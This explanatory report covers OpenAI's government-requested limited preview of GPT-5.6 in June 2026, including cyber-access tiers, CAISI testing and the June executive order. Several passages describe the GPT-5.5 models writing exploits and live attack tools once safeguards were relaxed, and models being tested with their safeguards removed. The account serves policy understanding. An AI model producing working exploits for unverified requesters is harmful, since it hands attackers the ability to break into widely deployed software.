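# OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request

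## What is a limited preview, and who in Washington tests AI models?

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced three AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. At the US government's request, it first offered them only to a small group of trusted partner organisations whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July.

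### How a model reaches its users

The GPT-5.6 models run on servers, and customers reach them over the internet through three channels. ChatGPT is the app and website where people type questions and get answers. Codex is a tool for programmers. The user describes a job, and the model reads the existing code, writes new code and runs it. The API (application programming interface) lets another company's software send text to the model and receive a reply, and OpenAI bills that company by the amount of text.

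Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' products, which connect to the models through the API. Cursor, a code editor, and Lovable, a service for building apps, both offer the models to their customers, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of the July release, includes endorsements from executives of both firms. If OpenAI withholds a model from such a firm, the firm can't offer it to its users.

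Control over access makes a staged release possible. The developer can offer the model through one channel before another, admit some customers before others, and withdraw access if something goes wrong. A developer gives up most of this control when it publishes an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download.

A limited preview gives a small, named set of customers access to a model before general availability, when any customer can use it. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the June preview ran only through the API and Codex, so people who used only ChatGPT had to wait. Developers have their own reasons for starting small; OpenAI wanted to learn, among other things, how often its safeguards (the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help) would interrupt legitimate work.

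General availability ended the limit that the government had asked for, but access still depended on payment and identity checks. On 9 July, people with free accounts got Terra, the middle model, in Codex and ChatGPT Work, while paying subscribers and developers using the API got Sol, the strongest. OpenAI reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for users who had proved their identity.

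### One skill, two uses

The government's worry about GPT-5.6 was cybersecurity. In software, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, like a faulty latch on a house window. An exploit is a working method of using the vulnerability to break into a system or damage it, like lifting the window frame while pushing so that the latch slips. A vulnerability is called a zero-day if the software's maker does not yet know about it or has not yet fixed it, because the maker has had zero days to deal with it. Software flaws are worse than faulty latches because the same flaw may be on millions of computers, and an attacker can try to exploit it from another country.

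People defending software do much of the same work as people attacking it. Both look for flaws, and both may want to try an exploit to confirm that it works. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request may come from a programmer who plans to repair the flaws or from someone looking for a way into a system. Defenders often need the exploit even after a repair, because the surest way to test the repair is to run the attack again and check that it fails.

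*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how OpenAI's models responded to two requests under different levels of access. The first asked for a working exploit of a publicly documented flaw in React, a common set of tools for building websites. GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner to detect affected versions. The same model, set up for a verified defender, wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. The second request was to run the attack against a live internet address. GPT-5.5 declined even when set up for a verified defender, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse less, built the tool.

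OpenAI said it had trained this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and had not designed it to be much more skilled. So most of the skill was already in the model that everyone could buy, and refusals, filters and identity checks kept attackers from using it. Whether such a model is safe to sell widely depends a good deal on how well those safeguards work.

OpenAI argued in July that overly strict refusals are a security risk, because defenders lose time while attackers turn to other models, including open-weight ones, and to the hacking tools they already have. The company has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion. The strength of the argument depends on how well the alternatives do the same work, which changes from month to month.

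### The government bodies

Five parts of the federal government come up repeatedly in the story of GPT-5.6.

- The Commerce Department deals with trade, export controls and technical standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.
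- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal networks and advises the operators of services such as power and water.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy among the agencies.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy, also in the White House, advises the president on science and technology.

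Of the five, only the Commerce Department has a unit set up to test commercial AI models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page under the unit's current name, describes the unit as industry's main point of contact for testing. It leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and it works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. It has also assessed foreign models, including GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released ten days before OpenAI's June announcement.

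CAISI is tiny for a body with that remit. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

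CAISI also had no law of its own in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's announcement, a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into statute. Until Congress passes such a law, an administration can reshape the unit largely as it likes, and the current one has done so twice. The unit began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its conversion into CAISI and promised a "pro-innovation" body. According to NIST's *Super intelligence*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed the institute to adopt that term, and it is now called CAISSI.

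In June 2026, no federal law required developers to get a licence before releasing an AI model, and this was still true in December. An executive order of 2 June, published as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), called for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government examine their most capable models before release. The framework was still voluntary when the White House finished it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact, which ABC News also described as voluntary.

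### Testing by agreement

Voluntary testing began nearly two years before GPT-5.6. In August 2024, the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release, study their abilities and risks, and suggest safety improvements, in collaboration with its British counterpart.

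The practice widened on 5 May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide versions of a model with the safeguards weakened or removed. This lets testers measure what the model could do for an attacker who got around its refusals. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across government, provides feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

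Under these arrangements, a company has to give the government access to its model and listen to the findings. NIST wrote of sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements". Neither of its two announcements mentions a power to delay a release or to decide which customers may have the product. A developer could send its model to CAISI, hear the results and still launch on the date it had already chosen.

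### OpenAI's own gatekeeping

Companies had meanwhile begun to restrict access voluntarily. In February 2026, OpenAI launched a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The programme was meant to establish who was making a request, because OpenAI often could not tell from the request alone whether its purpose was defensive. People doing security work could verify their identity and then have fewer requests refused. Research teams that needed more access could apply to an invitation-only part of the programme. All participants were still barred from stealing data, spreading malicious software and testing other people's systems without permission.

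On 14 April OpenAI expanded the programme, aiming to include thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added further tiers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its then current model that refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled software without its source code, as analysts do when they suspect a program is malicious. Only customers in the highest tiers could use it, starting with vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. Axios, in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), described this as a shift from limiting what models can do towards checking who can use them.

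About 50 government cyber defenders watched a demonstration of GPT-5.4-Cyber in Washington the following week. Axios's *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* cites a source who said government applicants were going through the same vetting as commercial ones. Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos Preview model more narrowly, giving it to around 40 companies and organisations, at least two of them in the federal government, and the NSA was testing it. Anthropic itself had decided not to release the model publicly because it considered the model's cyber abilities too risky. Axios also reported that both companies were working with agencies to settle who would have access, so officials were already involved in April.

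In May, OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. This was the permissive variant that built the live attack tool in the company's demonstration. OpenAI said that conversations with national security officials had informed its approach, but did not mention any request from them to limit the release.

### What changed in June

Neither limited previews nor government testing before a launch was unusual by June 2026. But Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, called this the first time that the US government had asked an American AI company, before a launch, to restrict who could buy a model. It was a first partly because of the timing. Earlier in June, a Commerce Department order had led Anthropic to take two models offline, but customers already had access to them.

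The request also covered more of OpenAI's products than the company's own restrictions had. In April and May, OpenAI held back special variants but sold the general models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, to everyone. In June, the limit applied to the whole GPT-5.6 family, including Luna, the cheapest model, so even a programmer who wanted help with an ordinary website had to wait.

OpenAI had not planned for this in April. It said then that it expected versions of its existing safeguards to be enough for its upcoming, more powerful models, with tighter limits only for variants trained to be permissive. It also objected to any attempt to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", preferring identity checks that would eventually run automatically. That principle is in some tension with a top tier whose members OpenAI picked itself, but the company had at least published a way for outsiders to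 apply. The June announcement gave outsiders no way to apply for the GPT-5.6 preview.

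## What did OpenAI announce on 26 June 2026, and who asked for it?

OpenAI published its announcement on Friday 26 June, a day after the press reported its main point. The company confirmed that the government had asked for a limited release, but did not name the officials who asked or give their reasons. Those details come from unnamed sources and a staff memo that reporters quoted.

### The days before the announcement

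By then OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the previews included meetings between OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and the White House in early June. A source told Axios that the previews began before Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline to comply with the Commerce Department's order. If that is right, OpenAI did not start talking to the government just because of that order.

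In the week of the announcement, OpenAI gave senior officials its plan for a limited release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Altman and warned him not to go ahead, even on that small scale, until more agencies had signed off. The technology news site The Information first reported this, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* and Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* repeat its account.

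Axios reported that Altman and Lutnick discussed GPT-5.6 on Wednesday 24 June. According to its source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. This closely matches the warning in the other account, so both probably describe the same call. OpenAI launched the preview two days later, and none of these accounts identifies the agencies that signed off in between.

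Altman also told OpenAI's employees about the limited release that week, though reports differ on how. According to The Information, he told staff at a question session on Wednesday that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the government had asked for this. On Thursday 25 June he sent a memo saying the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Axios, summarising The Information's story on Thursday, wrote that he had shared the plan in a memo, while SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) says he disclosed it at the Wednesday session.

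Altman spoke on Wednesday and wrote the memo the next day, and Axios mentioned only the memo. The site's account of the Wednesday session came from two people familiar with the matter, but the phrase "customer by customer" is quoted from the memo, so it is harder to attribute to a listener's faulty memory.

The Information published its story on Thursday, and Axios followed the same day, citing its own source. A White House spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the request, saying only that the White House "continues to collaborate with frontier AI labs" on shared approaches to the technology, according to The Decoder.

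On Friday OpenAI published its post and briefed reporters. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of Mythos 5, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported. Fable 5, the version Anthropic had presented as safer, was still offline.

### Who asked, and the reason given

A source told Axios that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director under Sean Cairncross and the Office of Science and Technology Policy under Michael Kratsios. The Information named the same offices but, according to The Decoder, reported only that the push for a phased release came out of talks with them, which leaves room for a plan that the two sides worked out together. OpenAI wrote that it was starting small "at their request", which supports Axios's account that there was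 a request, though OpenAI attributed it only to the US government.

Lutnick may have stepped in, after the White House offices had been negotiating for weeks, partly because the government's testing unit, CAISI, belongs to his department. OpenAI also had a recent reason to take his call seriously. According to The Information, officials elsewhere in the government had raised no objection when Anthropic told them it planned to release Fable 5, but the Commerce Department forced the model offline days after its launch.

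Axios' source said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, a reference to the Anthropic models whose skill at finding and exploiting software flaws had alarmed officials since April. The source said the administration wanted to be sure that companies with models that powerful had adequate safeguards, but denied that it was suddenly taking a tougher approach to the industry.

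This explanation comes from one unnamed person, and Axios did not say whether that person worked for the government, OpenAI or neither. Anyone defending the request would want to present it as a technical judgement about one model. OpenAI's results give the comparison some support, since the company rated Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws.

The explanation fits Sol better than the other two models. OpenAI described Terra as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy, and Luna was even cheaper than Terra. OpenAI reported that all three became much better at cyber tasks when they had more time to reason, so officials may have worried about the whole family. But neither Axios's source nor OpenAI's announcement explained why the limit had to cover the two cheaper models.

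### Three models at three prices

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced a new way of naming its models. The number marks the generation, and the names Sol, Terra and Luna (Latin for sun, earth and moon) mark levels of ability. OpenAI can update one level without updating the others.

OpenAI charges API customers by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. Input tokens are everything the customer sends, including documents and code, and output tokens are what the model generates. The last column of the table gives the cost of a job in which the customer sends 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and the model generates 10,000.

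| Model | Role | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Strongest model | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Everyday work | $2.50 | $15.00 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Speed and low cost | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.16 |

Terra costs half as much per token as Sol, and Luna a fifth as much, for both input and output. Customers who send the same text repeatedly, as programming tools do with a project's code, can pay to have it stored. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store the text and a tenth of the normal price each time the model rereads it. For Sol, that is $6.25 per million tokens stored and $0.50 per million reread, so storing text saves money by its second use.

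Sol was not expensive compared with its competitors. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) cites a comparison by the software developer Simon Willison, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus models cost $5 for input and $25 for output, and Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. Willison cautioned that such prices are no longer enough to compare what models cost to use. Customers can set how long a model reasons before it answers, and longer reasoning uses more tokens, so two models with the same price per token can produce very different bills.

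Sol also had two settings for hard problems. "Max" gave it the most time to reason, and "ultra" split the job among several subagents, which are copies of an AI model that work on separate parts of a task. OpenAI also planned a faster version of Sol that would run on hardware from the chip company Cerebras at up to 750 tokens a second. It would be available from July, at first only to selected customers.

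### The terms of access

The preview opened to about 20 companies, and OpenAI expected to add more the following week. The WIRED article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported that the additions would include some international partners. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, by contrast, had barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from two models.

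OpenAI set out the conditions for joining in a customer help page, *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. The preview did not include ChatGPT, and a paid ChatGPT subscription did not qualify anyone to join. Only organisations with an OpenAI account representative (an employee assigned to a particular business customer) could take part. OpenAI contacted the organisations it had selected and had no waiting list for others.

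Security researchers had no special way to join the preview, even if they had already passed the identity checks of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Organisations that had tried the models at an earlier, experimental stage were not guaranteed a place either.

Even after an invited organisation had completed its enrolment, its access was still "subject to review", and OpenAI might switch it on later. OpenAI did not say who carried out this review. Access covered only the accounts named in an organisation's approval, and the API and Codex needed separate approvals. A firm might therefore be able to build GPT-5.6 into its own software but not use it in Codex, or the other way round.

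Each partner's contract with OpenAI determined whether the partner could offer GPT-5.6 to its own customers. Those contracts are private, so we can infer little from a list of about 20 partners about how many people used the models.

### How OpenAI and the government chose the partners

All that is known about the selection is that OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it. Company executives described the process this way to reporters on 26 June but, according to the WIRED article, could not share details of how the White House was approving customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) gave the same description in the Fortune article *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

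OpenAI therefore made the first selection from its existing business customers. Officials could respond only to the names OpenAI put forward, unless they also suggested their own, which no one has reported. It is also not public who read the list, what they looked for, how long they took or whether OpenAI could contest an answer. Roytburg and Nolan reported critics' warning that, without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour some companies over others. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-author of a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight."

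OpenAI's public announcement suggested a much smaller role for the government than Altman's memo did. The announcement mentioned partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Taken literally, this means that OpenAI chose the customers and told officials who they were. On that reading, officials could object to a customer but not block it. Altman's phrase in the memo, "approving access customer by customer", means that each customer needed the government's approval.

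Most of the evidence favours Altman's version. Axios reported that the government had approved the participating companies, and that OpenAI had not expected to need approval for each one. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press report, also described the partners as approved by the administration. Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's control when writing to his own employees. If anything, a chief executive would want to reassure them that the company still controlled its product.

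Approval of each customer fits poorly with the executive order of 2 June, in which, according to the WIRED article, the administration promised not to turn its voluntary review into a de facto "licensing regime". Yet OpenAI submitted its customers' names for feedback and said before the public release on 9 July that it had received a green light from government leadership (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

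"Feedback" could have meant comments that OpenAI was free to ignore, or a list with some customers' names crossed out. The clearest evidence would be a case in which the government objected to a customer and OpenAI either admitted it anyway or dropped it, but no such case is publicly known.

OpenAI did not name any of the partners when it announced the preview, as the Associated Press noted that day. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a later summary from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI had not disclosed even what kinds of organisations they were. Anthropic gave slightly more detail about the recipients of Mythos 5, describing them as "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". DeepLearning.AI put their number at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies.

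No organisation on OpenAI's list is publicly known to have been left out of the preview, but this is weak evidence that the government approved them all. OpenAI chose whom to invite and took no applications, so a company that officials rejected might never have learned that OpenAI had proposed it. OpenAI would have known, but it had good reason not to disclose a rejection while it was still asking the same officials to let it release the models to everyone.

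### OpenAI's objection and its reason for complying

OpenAI objected to the process in the same post that announced it. The company wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. It said these people included ordinary users, developers, businesses, partners abroad and cyber defenders, the last of whom the government presumably wanted to help. Altman had also written in his memo to staff that the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model".

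OpenAI said it complied because this was the fastest way to a general release. It called the preview a short-term step and "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Altman had made the same argument at Wednesday's staff session. OpenAI accepted a short delay in the hope of avoiding a longer one, and did not say that it now shared the government's view of the danger. According to Axios, OpenAI said that officials knew of its plan for a wider launch and supported it, provided that the extra testing raised no concerns.

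OpenAI also had its own safety reasons for starting small, which makes it harder to tell how much of the delay the government caused. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it was phasing the release because the model's abilities had jumped and tests could not capture every way people might use it or combine it with other tools. Axios reported that the company had seen a staggered release as a possibility but had not expected a limit of about 20 partners, with the government approving each one. The request probably made the preview smaller and stricter than OpenAI would have chosen, but OpenAI might not have released Sol to everyone on 26 June even without it.

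OpenAI also wanted its cooperation to lead to a "repeatable process for future model releases". On the day of the announcement, its executives told reporters that the voluntary framework called for in the June order did not exist yet.

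## What did the June executive order let the government ask for?

In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to design the voluntary framework that OpenAI was waiting for. The order gave no official the power to hold a model back. The agencies were still working on the framework in late June, so OpenAI and the government improvised a procedure that only partly followed the order.

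### Why the White House turned to reviewing models

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump revoked a 2023 order on AI by President Biden. Biden's order had required developers to give the government the results of their own safety tests, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). A few weeks after the revocation, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

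The administration changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic described three cases. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. FFmpeg, a widely used video program, had a flaw in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

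Anthropic benefits when people believe its models are powerful. But outsiders could check these three cases, because the software's maintainers had already fixed the flaws when Anthropic described them. By June, the roughly 50 organisations that first received the model had also found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic could withhold Mythos Preview, but it expected other companies to reach the same level soon. In early May, Axios wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, had done so. If so, the White House could not rely on one company's caution to keep such skills away from attackers.

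Around the end of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings about the security risks of advanced AI, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups. The office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI models used by federal, state and local government. One of Axios' sources said this plan predated Mythos, so Anthropic's warning probably sped up existing work. Officials disagreed about how far to go. Economic and technology policy officials worried about delaying new products, while national security officials worried about a major cyberattack.

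### The draft that Trump dropped in May

By 8 May the White House had a draft order that would not require companies to get government approval for their models, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft also put off the question of what to do if the voluntary tests showed that a model was dangerous.

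Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, had called the president to object. Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies down and help China. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead.

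Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who run the AI developers xAI and Meta, had also helped persuade the White House. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". These explanations are compatible, and nobody outside the conversations can say which mattered most.

Fortune (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting. In June, OpenAI objected to the way the government was controlling access to GPT-5.6, but that process had grown out of an idea OpenAI supported.

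Trump signed a revised version in private twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Senior aides had persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to the University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The signed order barely differs from the May draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full. The only two substantive changes are in Section 3, which covers new models.

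The first difference is that the government's early access fell from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group, a Washington lobbying firm. The shorter period also reduces the number of models under review at once, which makes a big difference to a testing body as small as CAISI. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite policy analyst Neil Chilson's observation that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, about six models could be under review at once with a 90-day period, but only about two with a 30-day period.

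The second difference is whom the agencies designing the framework had to consult. The draft named the director of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, while the signed order named the Commerce Secretary, acting through that director. The change was small because the secretary already supervised NIST, but it gave the secretary, Howard Lutnick, a formal role in the process three weeks before he called Sam Altman about GPT-5.6. That role was only consultative and gave him no authority over developers.

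In the May draft that Gizmodo published, the framework was already voluntary, and the clause ruling out a licensing requirement was identical to the one in the signed order. Some reports made the change between the two sound much larger. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the draft as proposing mandatory testing for 90 days.

### Who decides which models count

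Most of the June order deals with the government's own computer security. Section 3 gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a test process and a framework for developers. The three were the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the director of the NSA, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the director of CISA. They had to consult several others, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology adviser. According to Axios' source, the White House offices headed by those two advisers asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The three officials in charge do not appear in the public accounts of the request.

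Under clause (a), the agencies must develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cybersecurity, and set the threshold a model must pass to be a "covered frontier model". The clause then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, after consultation with other officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold or to judging a particular model. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, takes it to include judging particular models. On either reading, an intelligence agency makes the final decision rather than the Commerce Department, even though CAISI is part of Commerce.

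The definition depends only on cyber ability. A model that excelled at designing dangerous biological viruses but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. Other laws define the most advanced models by the amount of computation used to train them. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) cites state laws in California and New York, which apply above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the European Union's AI Act, which presumes a serious risk above 10²⁵.

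Training compute is a crude measure of danger, since a small, well-trained model may be better at hacking than a large one. But developers can calculate it themselves before they start training. Under the June order, they may have to ask the government whether a model is covered, and officials only have to share their assessments "as appropriate". WSGR Data Advisor says the order sets no deadline for an answer and gives developers little way to challenge one.

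### What developers may do

Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework. It lists three things that developers "would be able to" do, so all three are optional for the company and give the government no power.

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. It may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the company's secrets.
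3. It may work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access, in order to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

In the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30 days run before release to the trusted partners, as Latham & Watkins pointed out the day after the signing. Many reports, including Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), instead described the 30 days as a period before public release.

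The mistake matters because it leaves out the stage between government access and public release. Under the order, the government gets the model first, for up to 30 days. Trusted partners get it next, for a period the order does not limit, and any public release comes after that. A developer that joins the framework therefore cannot know the longest delay to expect. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* warns that a model could stay with the government and a few favoured firms indefinitely.

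That would require the developer's cooperation, and a company that has spent heavily on a model normally wants to sell it widely. Just Security argues that the largest developers may gain more from a close relationship with the White House than they lose from delay, especially if the arrangement keeps smaller competitors out. OpenAI publicly objected to the limit in June, which gives this theory little support.

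The order also does not define "trusted partner". Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order despite the risk of favouritism in choosing partners, because they thought that without an agreed procedure the government would still seek access to new models, but privately and on terms that varied from case to case.

Companies face no penalty under the order for staying out of the framework. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a company that declined might find it harder to win government contracts or to become a trusted partner for other developers' models.

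### What clause (c) rules out

Clause (c) states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Preclearance means getting government permission before releasing a product. The White House advertised this clause in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

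The clause only stops an agency from citing Section 3 as its authority for a licensing system. It does not forbid the agency to use powers it has from another source. Just Security argues that even without the clause, Section 3 could not have created a licensing system, because a president needs a specific statute to impose such a requirement on an industry and the order relies on none.

Section 5(a) keeps those other powers intact by stating that nothing in the order impairs "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". The Commerce Department's power to control exports, for example, rests on laws and regulations that the June order did not change. WSGR Data Advisor noted that clause (c) "does not speak to export controls" and that a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for such controls. On 12 June, ten days after the order was signed, the department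 used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's actions a stark contradiction of clause (c). This is a fair criticism of the policy, because the White House had presented the order as a partnership with industry, then forced two models offline within two weeks. But the export controls did not breach the order's text, since Commerce did not need Section 3 to impose them.

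A developer would also struggle to enforce clause (c), because under Section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If OpenAI had thought that customer-by-customer approval amounted to preclearance, it would have needed some other law as the basis for a lawsuit.

Critics had expected the voluntary system to become compulsory in practice. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the order had created a licensing system that was voluntary in name only, with requirements that even the administration did not know. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* saw more promise in the order, because a proper mandatory system would need a government test that shows when a model has become dangerous.

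Both descriptions overstate what the order had produced by late June. No test was finished yet, and the pressure on developers came mainly from what the government had just done to Anthropic.

### The procedure applied to GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched the preview on 26 June, 24 days into the 60 days the agencies had to finish their work. The government's request came slightly earlier, since Altman had told his staff about it by 25 June. Even if Trump had signed the draft on 21 May, the agencies would have had until 20 July, so the delay in signing does not explain why there was no framework.

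The table sets the steps in Section 3 beside what happened.

| Step under the June order | What happened with GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| The government sets a threshold, using a classified test | No threshold was publicly known, and the deadline was 1 August |
| The developer asks whether its model is covered | There was no known threshold to ask about |
| The government has access for up to 30 days before trusted partners do | Officials saw previews for about a month, but testing continued after partners had access |
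| The developer and the government select trusted partners together | OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback |
| The developer releases the model to everyone | OpenAI waited for the government's agreement, which the order does not require |

GPT-5.6 therefore did not go through the first two steps, which determine whether the rest of the procedure applies to a model. The government treated it as a model the order was meant for before anyone had defined which models those were.

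The early access was closer to what the order described. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, so the government had roughly the time the order provided for. A full 30 days ending on 26 June would have begun on 27 May, six days before Trump signed the order.

But a preview can mean anything from a demonstration to unrestricted use of the model, and Lutnick was still asking on 24 June whether all the relevant agencies had tested GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that CAISI carried out additional testing before the general release. Under the order, the government would have had exclusive access to the model first, but at least some of the testing of GPT-5.6 took place while about 20 companies were already using it.

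The preview most resembled the third option in clause (b), the joint selection of partners, and OpenAI used the order's phrase "trusted partners". The order included a stage in which a few jointly chosen organisations would have a model before everyone else. The Next Web (2026) was therefore only partly right to call the government-managed access list a step beyond the order's framework, and Quartz (2026) was only partly right that the restricted release went further than voluntary review.

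The preview went further than clause (b), which describes the developer and the government collaborating on the choice of who gets early access. Altman told his staff that the government was approving each customer. The order also links early access to secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure, but OpenAI kept its customer list secret, so the public can't tell whether that purpose guided the choice.

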